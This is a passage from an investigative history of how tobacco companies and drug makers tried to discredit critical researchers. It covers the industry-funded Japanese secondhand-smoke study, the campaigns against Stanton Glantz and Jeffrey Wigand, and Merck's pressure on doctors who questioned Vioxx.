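In April 1991 Robert Pages, of Philip Morris's research staff, told a senior vice president that the study had a very good chance of producing data against "the apologists for Hirayama". The companies wanted Japanese investigators because they thought nobody would believe a foreign study. Christopher Proctor, a British scientist who worked for the industry's law firm Covington & Burling and later for British American Tobacco, was to direct it from "behind the scenes" and stay off the list of authors. The executives discussed passing the money through the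 Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR), an industry-funded body, and one wrote that "One may wish to use a CIAR cover for this project". In the end Philip Morris paid, with help from five other companies. Covington & Burling took $30,000 for managing the project and marked the edited proposal as confidential legal work, which would help keep the proposal out of court.

Interviewers questioned 400 wives in Osaka and Shizuoka and collected their urine, which a laboratory at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Of 318 women who said they did not smoke, 28 (just under 9%) had cotinine levels typical of a smoker. Explaining away Hirayama's result would have taken about a fifth. But Peter Lee, a British statistician and long-standing industry consultant, concluded in an occupational health journal in 1995 that studies like Hirayama's had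 "little scientific basis". He was the paper's sole author, though the original plan had named him only as an adviser.

Hong and Bero found seven drafts. The first named two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, as authors, the second added Lee, and the other five named only Lee. Hong and Bero couldn't tell from the documents why the names changed. Yano later explained that he had refused to accept Proctor's interpretation of the data, and that Lee had published it without his consent. He said he never saw the early drafts that named him. Yano had known from the start that the tobacco industry was paying, and by the time he wrote he had good reason to distance himself from the project. But his account is supported by notes from an industry meeting in June 1993, which record that the Japanese authors "felt uncomfortable" and were reluctant to publish.

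Yano also objected to Lee's conclusions. The same urine test had classed 8 of 78 women who admitted smoking as non-smokers. Japanese women had no obvious reason to pretend to smoke, so he thought the test was unreliable. This isn't decisive, because a smoker who had not smoked for several days could also test low. A better argument came from the nicotine monitors that 100 of the women had worn for a week. The monitor readings matched the women's own reports of their exposure but not the urine results. Yano's team also found no real difference in diet or lifestyle between wives exposed to smoke and the others. Lee's paper left out both of these results.

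A tobacco company spokesman quoted by HealthDay defended the study by saying it clearly stated that tobacco money had supported it. The acknowledgements do thank "several companies of the tobacco industry" for financial support, but they do not mention that the companies had edited the proposal, that their lawyers had managed the work, or that the scientist who ran the fieldwork disagreed with the paper.

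Yano also complained about anti-smoking campaigners. After a misleading Japanese translation of Hong and Bero's article appeared, they accused him of attacking Hirayama and demanded that his medical school censor his work. When he published his data, he argued that the data supported Hirayama.

Hirayama's main finding has held up, though the effect is probably smaller than he reported. He put the lung cancer risk for all non-smoking wives of smokers at about 1.8 times the normal level. Official reviews between 1986 and 1998 gave estimates from about 1.2 to 1.5, and Akiba and Kinjo cite a pooled analysis of nine Japanese studies, including his own, that gave 1.28. By 1986, 13 studies had appeared, and the US Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Ong and Glantz credit the controversy the industry stirred up with drawing other epidemiologists to the question.

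### Letters to the editor about Stanton Glantz

Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received the leaked Brown & Williamson papers in 1994. By then the companies had been watching him for years. The main account of what they did to him is *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009). Landman and Glantz acknowledge that his co-authorship opens them to accusations of bias. Anne Landman searched the archive and wrote the article, which draws on about 500 documents and quotes many of them. Readers can look up the documents, but the authors' interpretations of them call for more caution.

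In May 1990 Glantz and a colleague, William Parmley, told a conference that secondhand smoke killed about 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. The heart disease claim was new and open to fair criticism, since Hirayama's 1981 paper had found no such effect. The *New York Times* covered the presentation, and the Tobacco Institute sent the newspaper a letter of protest. When the letter did not appear, several scientists wrote to complain without mentioning that they belonged to the Institute's secret Scientific Witness Program.

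Glantz and Parmley published their research in the journal *Circulation* in January 1991. R.J. Reynolds openly attacked Glantz as a "back door prohibitionist" in letters to newspapers, but after that year the companies mostly worked through other people. *Circulation* printed three critical letters, all of which came from the industry, but only one disclosed this. Joseph Wu, a biochemist in New York, faxed three drafts of a letter to Covington & Burling for suggestions, and the Tobacco Institute paid him $3,867 although the journal rejected it. Another consultant billed $3,825 at $225 an hour. Mantel offered to write a response for about $60,000, but Philip Morris declined for budgetary reasons.

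Some of these critics may well have believed what they wrote. One objected that the studies had not allowed for differences in diet, a relevant criticism that could have been right even though the critics were paid. But an editor who receives many letters will naturally take them as a sample of what scientists think, and the Tobacco Institute had commissioned these.

The companies also wanted to keep the figures out of government reports. The Environmental Protection Agency had included the 37,000 deaths in a draft compendium on secondhand smoke. Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia and an ally of the industry, called the claim "outlandish" in a letter to the agency's head. He later helped delay the agency's main report on the subject by two and a half years. The agency never published the compendium.

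### The attack on his grant

In 1994 the National Cancer Institute gave Glantz $598,686 over three years to study tobacco policy. One of the grant's five projects compared the tobacco industry's donations to state legislators with how they voted. Philip Morris then drafted an "Action Plan: Scientists" for dealing with researchers whose work it called faulty. Glantz was the only researcher the company named. It proposed taking out advertisements that would be "extremely embarrassing" to scientists, writing to their deans and department heads, and making an issue of public funding, all through "credible third parties". It also wanted to reach friends on the congressional committees that set agencies' budgets, while keeping the tobacco industry's profile low.

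Landman and Glantz compare this plan with what happened to Glantz and conclude that Philip Morris carried it out. The match is weaker than it looks, because they include letters to journals from 1991 and 1992, and the plan was written after the 1994 grant. The companies were already doing some of what the plan proposed, and other parts might have happened without it. Company memos do, however, directly discuss the fight over the grant.

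The attack on the grant began in February 1995 with a report by a researcher for the American Smokers Alliance, who accused the Cancer Institute of paying for a "witch hunt". Philip Morris had spent $10,000 bringing 40 smokers together to found the Alliance, and later gave it a mailing list of 10,000 names and at least $35,000. On 14 March an advertisement attacking Glantz and his grant appeared in the *Washington Times*, with a request to cut it out and post it to Congress. The "130/10 Club", described as citizens who gave $10 a month to expose government waste, signed it. Steve Handman, the Alliance's president, ran the club. Philip Morris told *USA Today* that it had no part in the effort.

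In April, Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky asked the health secretary, Donna Shalala, to stop the grant. She refused and defended it. That July the economist Thomas DiLorenzo attacked Glantz on *Technopolitics*, a public television programme to which Philip Morris gave $630,000 between 1993 and 1995. He followed this with an article in the *National Review*. The magazine identified him only as a professor at Loyola College, although he had worked on projects for both Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds.

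Meanwhile a House subcommittee chaired by John Porter, an Illinois Republican, was writing the Cancer Institute's budget. In July the appropriations committee objected in a report to the study of donations. It did not name Glantz, but the description fitted only his grant. The committee said it was "not rendering judgment on the merits" but that such research did not belong at the Cancer Institute. The House passed the bill on 4 August. Philip Morris's Washington staff then asked each other who would be "the industry's horse in the Senate" to push "what we got in the House". In December one of them recorded that Porter's office had assured an R.J. Reynolds employee that the next funding bill would stop the money for Glantz.

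Whether a cancer institute should pay to study legislators' votes is a question about public spending on which people can reasonably disagree. The best argument for paying is that the Surgeon General had called for research on tobacco lobbying in 1989. The answer has no bearing on whether Glantz's findings were true, but the advertisement, the television programme and the senator's letter conflated the two questions, making the claim that his work wasn't cancer research sound like a claim that it wasn't science.

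Glantz heard about the plan from a staff member whose sister interned for a congressman on the subcommittee. He wrote to colleagues, and the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association lobbied for him. In October, 29 prominent doctors and academics, including the former Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, signed an advertisement in the *New York Times*. John Seffrin, the president of the American Cancer Society, built pressure on Porter in his home district.

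The dispute over Glantz's grant ended in a compromise. In April 1996 the Cancer Institute's new director told the subcommittee that it had stopped paying for the study of donations and moved the money to the rest of the grant. The American Cancer Society then gave Glantz $74,000 to finish the study, which left him with slightly more money overall. Researchers without a national charity's support might not have done as well. Industry lobbyists were still lobbying Porter's subcommittee that August.

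### Complaints to his university, and a lawsuit

In 1994 Glantz and Lisa Smith reported that smoking bans had not reduced restaurants' revenue, which undercut one of the industry's main arguments to local councils. In 1997 the National Smokers Alliance (not the American Smokers Alliance), which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller had set up for Philip Morris, paid an economist, Michael Evans, $10,000 to criticise the paper. Evans presented his critique at a press conference that April.

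Thomas Humber, the Alliance's president, had worked for Brown & Williamson, Philip Morris and Burson-Marsteller. He wrote to the president of the University of California suggesting that Glantz and Smith return the public money that funded the study. He also asked the *American Journal of Public Health* to reconsider the paper. The editor, Mervyn Susser, was defending a paper his own journal had published, but he sent Evans's critique to outside reviewers before calling it "a mélange of scientifically inadmissible manipulations". Glantz and Smith published minor corrections that did not change their conclusions.

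Humber then wrote to the Alliance's members in California, inviting them to join a new group, Californians for Scientific Integrity. They would not have to pay anything, attend meetings or write letters. On 1 July 1997 the group sued the university and two state departments, alleging that Glantz had committed scientific misconduct by deliberately misrepresenting his restaurant data. The university told the court that the suit's real aim was "to muzzle scientists". The judge dismissed the case in November because there was no legal basis for a claim against the university, and two appeals failed. The court never ruled on the data.

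The university's staff spent a great deal of time on depositions and demands for documents. Glantz kept his job, his grant and his freedom to publish. The Alliance had asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to cancel his consulting contract, but the agency kept him on. When a smokers' group complained about Glantz, his university defended him in court, whereas Needleman's university had investigated him over a complaint from two psychologists.

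### "Sound science" and the charge in reverse

Californians for Scientific Integrity was one of several groups that defended the industry by appealing to good scientific method. In 1993 Philip Morris, working through the public relations firm APCO, had launched The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. It campaigned against supposedly bad research on many subjects, including secondhand smoke, so that cigarettes would not appear to be its main concern. Steven Milloy, the columnist who wrote harshly about Needleman, later became its director. The industry also adopted the phrase "junk science" in the 1990s, according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*.

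The companies had a network of paid scientists behind these groups. *Tobacco industry efforts at discrediting scientific knowledge of environmental tobacco smoke* (2001), a review of company documents mostly from 1985 to 1995, found that industry lawyers had a large say in which research went ahead, and that the companies hid unfavourable results produced by their own scientists.

Some epidemiologists say that anti-smoking campaigners behave the same way. James Enstrom, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a paper in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003 that found no clear link between husbands' smoking and wives' deaths. The paper disclosed support from the tobacco industry. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom accuses Glantz of a long campaign of "false and misleading statements" against him. Phillips (2007) reports in *Warning* that he asked for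 papers about political threats to epidemiologists and expected some about industry or government, but every submission was about anti-tobacco activists.

That doesn't show that activists are the bigger threat, since a call for papers isn't a survey and he published only two of the replies. But Yano's experience suggests that the complaint has some merit. Glantz's attacks on Enstrom fall outside the definition of a discrediting campaign because no company paid for them, and Enstrom's tobacco funding was relevant. But that funding doesn't show that Enstrom's figures were wrong, just as the Cancer Institute's funding of Glantz didn't show that his were.

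### Jeffrey Wigand's dossier

Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, headed research at Brown & Williamson in Louisville, Kentucky, from 1989 until the company fired him in 1993. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, had lied to Congress when he said he did not believe nicotine was addictive. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared that Brown & Williamson would sue the network for getting Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement. In November the company sued Wigand, and he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry.

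Brown & Williamson's lawyers had by then hired the Investigative Group, a detective firm run by Terry Lenzner, a former lawyer for the Senate Watergate committee. The firm compiled a file of about 500 pages titled "The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record". The file contained allegations that he had committed crimes, made false insurance claims, and lied on his CV and under oath, along with material about his mental health. John Scanlon, a New York public relations consultant working for the company, promoted the allegations to journalists.

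The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the file and checked its main claims. On 1 February 1996 it reported that many of the serious allegations rested on scant or contradictory evidence, and that some were plainly false. For example, the file included a claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting, which he hadn't. Three days later CBS broadcast the interview in full. By then, coverage had shifted to Brown & Williamson's treatment of Wigand.

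The company had some reason to question Wigand's honesty. Hirayama and Glantz published data that other people could check, so their private lives were irrelevant. Wigand was a witness, and some of what he described had happened in meetings, so believing him partly meant taking his word for it. Proof that he had lied under oath would have mattered a great deal, and much more than his mental health or his insurance claims for lost property. The company's file mixed all of these together and got some of them wrong, which made it a poor way to judge whether he was telling the truth about cigarettes.

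His word also mattered less and less as documents came out. Wigand said that company lawyers interfered with research records. In August 1994, a year before he spoke to CBS, the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (1994) had described a 1985 memo in which the Brown & Williamson lawyer J. Kendrick Wells discussed clearing "deadwood" from the research files, while the company was resisting demands for documents in court. On addiction, the Los Angeles Times' *BAT Exec Urged Firm to Admit Smoking-Disease Link* quoted a paper from British American Tobacco, whose parent group also owned Brown & Williamson, with the words "smoking is addictive/habituative". These papers don't prove what Sandefur personally believed. They do make Wigand's account easier to credit without knowing anything about his character. (He was not the source of the papers that reached Glantz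 in 1994.)

Wigand lost far more than Glantz did. He had earned about $300,000 a year and ended up teaching at a Louisville high school for roughly a tenth of that. His marriage also broke up. At the start, he had no university or cancer charity to defend him. Brown & Williamson dropped its lawsuit against him in 1997 as part of the industry's settlement talks with the states.

### The archive, the 2006 judgment and the industry now

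The companies released millions of documents after 1998, mostly memos, budgets, drafts, invoices, minutes and faxes. These revealed what Mantel charged and how many drafts Lee's paper went through. The British campaign group ASH sorted about 1,200 quotations from them by theme, and concluded that the companies had known since the 1950s that their product caused cancer. A collection of the most damaging quotations is a useful starting point, but it is selective, as lawyers' exhibits are, and isn't enough on its own.

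The 1998 settlement also closed the Tobacco Institute, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the Council for Tobacco Research, which had paid for much of the industry's outside science. When Judge Kessler found in 2006 that the companies had broken racketeering law, she barred them from rebuilding those bodies in any form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. She also ordered them to publish corrective statements about smoking, but they appealed for years and the statements first ran in late 2017. The judgment cost the companies little money because an appeals court had already ruled that they could not be made to hand over past profits.

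Philip Morris International, which Philip Morris's parent company split off in 2008, funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World from 2017. The *Document analysis* of the foundation's work found that its staff and grantees had attacked research that reflected badly on the industry, and that one grantee organisation had dismissed worries about e-cigarettes as "lies and junk science". Some scientists have stopped dealing with the industry. In *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology* (2018), Iso, Matsuo and colleagues announced that the Japanese journal would no longer consider papers on research funded by tobacco companies. The rule would have excluded Lee's paper and probably Yano's reanalysis of the same data.

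There is much less evidence from the last few years. *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* (2025) reports interviews with people involved in South Africa's proposed tobacco law, who said that the industry and its allies had tried to weaken the health lobby, partly by intimidating researchers. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a review of science denial, repeats an American health insurance executive's description of an industry that works to "neutralize and harass opponents", but that description relies on the same older history. The South African interviews are new evidence, though they come from people on one side of a political fight, and nobody can yet check them against the companies' files as Landman did with Glantz's story.

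## Merck and the doctors who questioned Vioxx

Patients can get a prescription drug only if a doctor orders it, so drug companies need doctors in a way that cigarette makers never did. They court doctors whose views shape what other doctors prescribe, known as opinion leaders, and pay many of them to give talks. The doctors who criticised Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, were often people the company had paid or hoped to pay. Patients and bereaved families later sued, and their lawyers obtained Merck's files through discovery. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* puts the files at 20 million pages.

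### The stomach, the heart and two trials

Merck put Vioxx on sale on 24 May 1999, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for osteoarthritis, according to *Vioxx, FDA, and NEJM* (Berman, 2021). Older painkillers such as aspirin and naproxen block both forms of an enzyme called COX. One form, COX-1, helps protect the stomach from its own acid, so people who take the older drugs for years can develop bleeding. The other form, COX-2, appears in response to inflammation, for example in an arthritic joint. Vioxx blocks only COX-2, so in theory it relieves pain without harming the stomach.

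The same selectivity could harm the heart. Blood vessels make prostacyclin, which widens them and discourages clots, while another substance, thromboxane, narrows them and helps clots form. A drug that reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane makes clots more likely, and a clot can block an artery that feeds the heart.

In March 2000 Merck announced the results of VIGOR, a trial in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen. The Vioxx patients had about half as many serious stomach problems, as Merck had hoped. They also had five times as many heart attacks, according to *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, a memo from a Democratic congressman to his party colleagues (Waxman, 2005). Few patients in either group had a heart attack, so the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.7 to 20. California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck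 Was Aware of Vioxx Risks* reports that a Merck scientist had proposed leaving out people at high risk of heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". It also reports that Edward Scolnick, the company's research chief, wrote to colleagues in 2000 that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there".

In its press releases, Merck said that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not harmed it. A trial that compares only these two drugs can't show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin, which prevents perhaps a fifth to a third of first heart attacks. But at the low end of the range, with a ratio of 1.7 between the heart attack rates on Vioxx and naproxen, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40%.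 Both explanations could also be partly right. If naproxen prevents 30% of heart attacks and Vioxx doubles them, the ratio is 2 divided by 0.7, or about 2.9, which is well within the range.

To settle whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk, Merck needed to compare it with a placebo, but it could not ethically leave people in arthritic pain for years. The evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that began in early 2000 and tested whether Vioxx stopped bowel polyps from coming back. In September 2004 the trial's independent safety board found about twice as many cardiovascular events among patients on Vioxx as among those on placebo, and recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September.

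About 20 million people had taken Vioxx by then, so even a small extra risk could mean many heart attacks. Waxman cites an estimate that 88,000 to 140,000 Americans had heart attacks, strokes or other serious complications because of the drug. Prospect reports that critics put the figure at up to 140,000 and think about a third of the cases were fatal. Prakash's *Merck Attempted to Quash Vioxx Criticism*, a 2005 report for the American broadcaster NPR, gives an estimate of at least 38,000 deaths, which Merck disputes. Researchers make such estimates by multiplying the extra risk seen in studies by the number of users, and the results depend on doses, how long people took the drug and how healthy their hearts were beforehand. The figures agree fairly well, since a third of 88,000 to 140,000 is about 29,000 to 47,000 deaths, but they may all come from the same calculation.

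### The list of doctors to "neutralise"

In April 2009 newspapers reported that Merck had drawn up a "hit list" of doctors, after Julian Burnside, a barrister for Australian patients suing the company, read parts of it aloud in the Federal Court in Melbourne. American jurors had heard about the list in July 2005, at the first Vioxx trial, when the Texas lawyer Mark Lanier questioned Nancy Santanello, the head of Merck's epidemiology department, about an email that staff had circulated two months after the drug's launch. According to Fox News' *Vioxx Plaintiff Targets Merck Marketing Team*, the email attached a list of "36 physicians to neutralize with background information and recommended tactics", and its writer added that colleagues had already "neutralized" some of them.

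The tactics included money. Beside one doctor's name, staff had written "Show me the money" and noted that Merck had given him $25,000 for a programme on treating arthritis. The email also mentioned a smaller group of doctors the company wanted to involve in its clinical research. The word "discredit" appeared beside the name of another doctor, whom staff had allegedly judged impossible to win over.

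6abc's *Civil suit on Vioxx uncovers fake articles* (2009) quotes a fuller entry by Merck staff on a prominent Philadelphia rheumatologist. Under his name they had put "NEUTRALIZED" in bold capitals. They called him "Not quite anti-Merck" and a "major advocate for Searle/Pfizer", the companies behind the rival painkiller Celebrex. They thought he might speak for Merck once Vioxx was on the market but were suspicious of his ties to Searle and Pfizer.

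The Australian plaintiffs claimed that "neutralise" meant "discredit". Merck's spokesman, Ronald Rogers, said it meant giving scientific data to a doctor who favoured a competing drug, in the hope of bringing him back to a neutral position. Merck's explanation fits the Philadelphia entry but is incomplete, because a $25,000 grant isn't scientific data. The plaintiffs' reading is also doubtful, because staff used "neutralise" and "discredit" as separate labels. *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors* (Moynihan, 2009) quotes an email about "problem" physicians whom "we must, at a minimum, neutralise", so neutralising was probably milder than discrediting. Much of it seems to have been an attempt to win doctors over, which may corrupt their judgement but doesn't lower anyone's trust in them.

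Merck had more trouble explaining "discredit". Santanello testified that it meant providing an alternative viewpoint. Susan Baumgartner, who worked in marketing on Vioxx, gave videotaped evidence at a federal trial in New Orleans in February 2006. According to an Associated Press report on PharmaGossip's *Merck* (2006), she recalled that the doctor had "discredited himself based on his own actions". The two explanations conflict, because Santanello took the word to mean something Merck planned to do and Baumgartner took it to mean something the doctor had already done. Baumgartner also said that nobody she knew at Merck had intimidated anyone, and that a colleague had come up with the name "bad guys list". The entry shows that somebody at Merck proposed discrediting a doctor, or at least wrote as if they had, but not that anyone did it.

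Merck staff wrote these emails between April and July 1999, and the VIGOR results came out the following March, so the doctors on the list can't have been raising the alarm about those results. Some may have had earlier doubts about the drug's safety, and Moynihan writes that people first raised such questions in 1999. But competition with Celebrex was also intense, and the Philadelphia entry is about the doctor's loyalty to a rival company. Press accounts that describe everyone on the list as a doctor who questioned the safety of Vioxx go beyond the published entries.

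The most quoted line from the Melbourne trial is "We may need to seek them out and destroy them where they live". Burnside read it to the court from an email excerpt, and Rout (2009), in *Merck and Co drew up doctor hit list*, reported it for *The Australian* without naming the sender or recipient. CBS News' *Merck Created Hit List to "Destroy," "Neutralize" or "Discredit" Dissenting Doctors* took the line from that newspaper and presented it as one of several emails complaining about doctors who disliked using Vioxx. Neither report gives the lines before it. "Them" may well mean the doctors on the list, but it could mean another group, and the writer could have been serious or showing off to colleagues. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of a plan, and much weaker than the emails about Singh, which have names and dates.

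Merck's public relations team in Melbourne rang reporters in the mornings to accuse them of "cherry picking" the evidence, according to *The Australian*'s account in Lawyers Weekly. The complaint has some merit for this one sentence, although Merck was in the best position to supply the rest of the email.

The trial also embarrassed the publisher Elsevier by revealing that it had produced *The Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine* with Merck's sponsorship. The journal looked independent but published no original research. Ego Seeman, a professor of medicine in Melbourne, told 6abc that he had found his name on its editorial board without having agreed to it. The journal did not attack anyone, but it made Merck's marketing look like independent science, as the cigarette companies' third-party allies had done for tobacco marketing.

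### The file on Gurkirpal Singh

Merck's file on Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford University researcher, contains the best evidence of what the company did to a critic. For *Part 1* of her 2005 investigation, Prakash obtained the file from people working with the plaintiffs. Singh had helped run an influential study showing that older painkillers often caused stomach bleeding, so he was an ideal advocate for Vioxx. Merck began courting him in the spring of 1998. He then gave 40 talks for the company in seven months, at up to $2,500 each, for a total of at most $100,000.

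After the VIGOR results came out, Singh asked Merck how many patients in each group had had heart attacks and strokes, and how many had died. He says the company's scientific education department told him for months that the figures would be available soon. He started mentioning his worries in lectures. On 19 June 2000, Baumgartner wrote that Merck "should not risk supporting the negative messages that he continues to deliver". The company cancelled many of Singh's talks.

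At least 23 Merck executives discussed Singh that June. On 5 June, Terry Strombom, a business director in San Francisco, warned against walking away from him completely because he "could impact us negatively if he chose to do so". The same day, Heather Robertson, another Merck employee, reported that Singh's main scientific contact at the company thought no amount of work would change his position and that "his information is scientifically accurate". This was one colleague's opinion, and it concerned the product information in Singh's talks, not the claim that Vioxx caused heart attacks. But at least some of the people deciding how to handle Singh had heard that the information in his talks was accurate.

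By July Singh was promoting Celebrex, and Pfizer was paying him. He told audiences that Merck would not answer his questions, and showed them a cartoon of a character hiding under a blanket. Merck staff counted nine hostile sessions in the Los Angeles area in three days. Pfizer's payments are a reason to trust Singh somewhat less, and he may also have resented losing his Merck fees. But he had asked Merck for the data while they were still on good terms, and the company could have given it to him.

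After an FDA advisory committee voted in February 2001 that physicians should hear about the VIGOR findings, Merck told its sales force, in capital letters, not to start discussions of the trial. If a doctor asked about it, representatives were to reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you." Waxman published these instructions but said he had no comparable files from other companies and couldn't say whether Merck was worse. Merck's Dennis Erb told the House committee that the sales presentations were "accurate and balanced", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*. The instructions came well after the 1999 list, but they make it harder to believe that Merck usually responded to doubtful doctors by giving them more data.

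### Calls to the critics' bosses

In October 2000 almost a dozen Merck executives helped prepare an account of Singh's activities for Louis Sherwood, a senior vice president and former chief of medicine at a medical school. One contributor mentioned having more than 80 emails about Singh and urged colleagues not to share the account with anyone who didn't need it. Singh says a friend inside the company told him around this time that Sherwood was going to "crush" him.

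Sherwood then phoned James Fries, the Stanford professor who supervised Singh. The opinion site OpEdNews, which drew on NPR's interviews, dates the call to Saturday 28 October 2000. Fries says that Sherwood called Singh "anti-Vioxx", suggested that he would "flame out", and spoke of consequences for Fries and Stanford. Fries got the impression that Merck might cut its support for research there. Sherwood denies making threats. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, told NPR that Sherwood had wanted to speak "peer to peer" and give a fellow academic his view of the science.

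Sherwood's own emails count against the explanation that he only wanted a discussion between colleagues. According to OpEdNews, he wrote that he would "keep the pressure on and get others at Stanford to help". He also told a Merck executive to let Singh know that the company had spoken to his boss, and to say that if the "Merck-bashing" continued, "further actions will be necessary (don't define it.)". He would have had no reason to hint at unspecified action if he had only wanted a discussion. Singh later described the pressure at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

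Fries made calls and learned that Sherwood had also complained to senior academics at seven other institutions about researchers who had criticised Vioxx. The blog Health Care Renewal, summarising a report in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes two of these researchers. Lee Simon, then at Harvard, said Sherwood had threatened to hurt his career if he kept lecturing about the drug's risks. Simon's boss, Steven Weinberger, confirmed that Sherwood had called but said the call had "nothing to do" with Simon's promotion and that Sherwood was "not at all threatening me". Thomas Stillman, of the University of Minnesota, had questioned the drug's safety, and a memo records that Sherwood complained to his boss.

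Weinberger and Fries may both be telling the truth about how Sherwood sounded. Drummond Rennie, the deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, argued on NPR that academics took such calls only because the caller represented large research grants. Sherwood would not have needed to mention money for a department head to think of it. The researcher, meanwhile, had no chance to answer, because he wasn't on the line. Needleman at least faced written charges and eventually got a public hearing. (SmithKline Beecham had also gone to the superiors of John Buse, who had doubts about its diabetes drug Avandia.)

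Fries did not rein Singh in. He wrote to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, to complain of "damage control by intimidation" against at least eight investigators. Rout dates the letter to October 2000, but *Doc Critical of Merck*, on a law firm's website, dates it to 9 January 2001. The later date is more likely, because Sherwood called on 28 October and Fries then had to find out about the other universities. In the letter, Fries wrote that he supposed he had been "mildly threatened" himself, which is milder than the description he later gave reporters.

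Merck's response to Fries amounted to a partial admission. David Anstice, who ran its business in the Americas, told him Sherwood's behaviour was "not the norm" and promised to act. John Yates, who succeeded Sherwood, called Stillman to apologise and, according to Simon, told him it "would never happen again". Sherwood retired in March 2002 with lifetime achievement awards from industry physicians and from medical school professors. The apologies are hard to reconcile with Mayer's later claim that the calls were a normal exchange between colleagues.

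Merck's Spanish subsidiary took one critic to court. The drug bulletin *Butlletí Groc* had raised the possibility that the VIGOR trial had been deliberately designed to play down the risk to the heart. The company demanded a retraction and space for a text of its own, and sued when the editor refused. It lost after a hearing in Madrid in January 2004 and did not appeal, according to Prescrire, a French drug bulletin. The suit was probably harder on the editor than a phone call would have been, but it let him defend himself before a judge.

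### What the courts decided

The patients' lawsuits were about whether Vioxx had injured people and whether Merck should have warned them, so the courts did not have to rule on how the company had treated Singh or the 36 doctors. Witnesses disagreed about what Merck had known. The cardiologist Eric Topol told a federal jury in Houston that the company knew the drug was risky years before the death at issue (Prakash, 2005, *Vioxx Jury Hears Misconduct Charge Against Merck*). Merck won some American cases and lost others. It eventually settled with American claimants for $4.85 billion without admitting fault, as Slashdot's *Drug Company Merck Drew Up Doctor "Hit List"* noted during the Melbourne trial.

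The Australian case was brought by Graeme Peterson, who took Vioxx for arthritic back pain from May 2001 and had a heart attack in December 2003. Justice Jessup gave his ruling in March 2010. His own summary, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Peterson v Merck Sharpe & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd* (2010), gives these answers to the main questions:

| Question | Jessup's answer |
|---|---|
| Did Vioxx raise the risk of heart attack? | Yes, it about doubled it |
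| Should Merck have known this before September 2004? | No |
| Did Merck turn a blind eye to the VIGOR results? | No |
| Was Merck negligent in its research, or in keeping Vioxx on sale? | No |
| Should the Australian subsidiary have warned Peterson's doctor of a possible risk? | Yes |
| Would a warning have kept Peterson off Vioxx? | Not proved |
| Did Vioxx contribute to Peterson's heart attack? | Yes |
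| Was Vioxx fit for relieving arthritic pain? | No |

Jessup thought there was a valid scientific basis for supposing that naproxen protected the heart about as well as aspirin. But he accepted the cardiologists' evidence that VIGOR was "a worrisome and important signal", and he found that Merck had seen it that way too. That helps Merck against the charge that it ignored the danger, but it makes the treatment of Singh look worse, because in the summer of 2000 Singh was telling doctors about a signal that the company itself took seriously.

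Jessup was harsher on the Australian subsidiary. According to Crikey, an Australian news site, he accused it of making "every effort to render inconspicuous" the message that Vioxx might promote clots. He said in his summary that the subsidiary's failure to warn, together with its emphasis on safety, amounted to misleading conduct. The appeal judges, however, later wrote that he had found the marketing was not misleading, because the company had amended its official product information after November 2001.

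Merck (2010) stated that the court had found it "not negligent in its development, scientific study and sale of Vioxx" and that its subsidiary had lost on two statutory claims. The statement did not mention the failure to warn. Peterson won A$330,465.35 on the two claims, which concerned whether the drug was fit for its purpose and of merchantable quality.

In October 2011, in *Merck Sharp & Dohme (Australia) Pty Ltd v Peterson*, three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia set the award aside and dismissed Peterson's case. They described the case against Vioxx as circumstantial, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks like any other. Doubling a risk makes it especially hard to say what caused one man's illness. If 10 of 1,000 similar men would have had heart attacks anyway and 20 did on Vioxx, the drug caused 10 of the 20, and the odds that it caused any particular one are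 even. Peterson had not challenged the finding that Merck did not deliberately ignore VIGOR, so the appeal left it in place.

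## SmithKline Beecham and John Buse

Vioxx did harm the heart, so it is easy now to side with the doctors Merck leaned on. Avandia, a diabetes pill from the British company SmithKline Beecham, is a harder case. In 1999 the company put pressure on a researcher who had suggested that the drug might cause heart trouble. Later evidence turned in his favour and then partly back again. (SmithKline Beecham merged with Glaxo Wellcome in 2000 to form GlaxoSmithKline, which had to answer for the affair when it became public in 2007.)

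### One minute of a talk

John Buse ran the diabetes centre at the University of North Carolina. Avandia belongs to the glitazones, a family of drugs that make the body respond better to insulin. Its rivals in 1999 were Rezulin, which had damaged some patients' livers, and the new drug Actos, which Takeda and Eli Lilly sold. Buse agreed to speak about these drugs at two medical societies' meetings that June.

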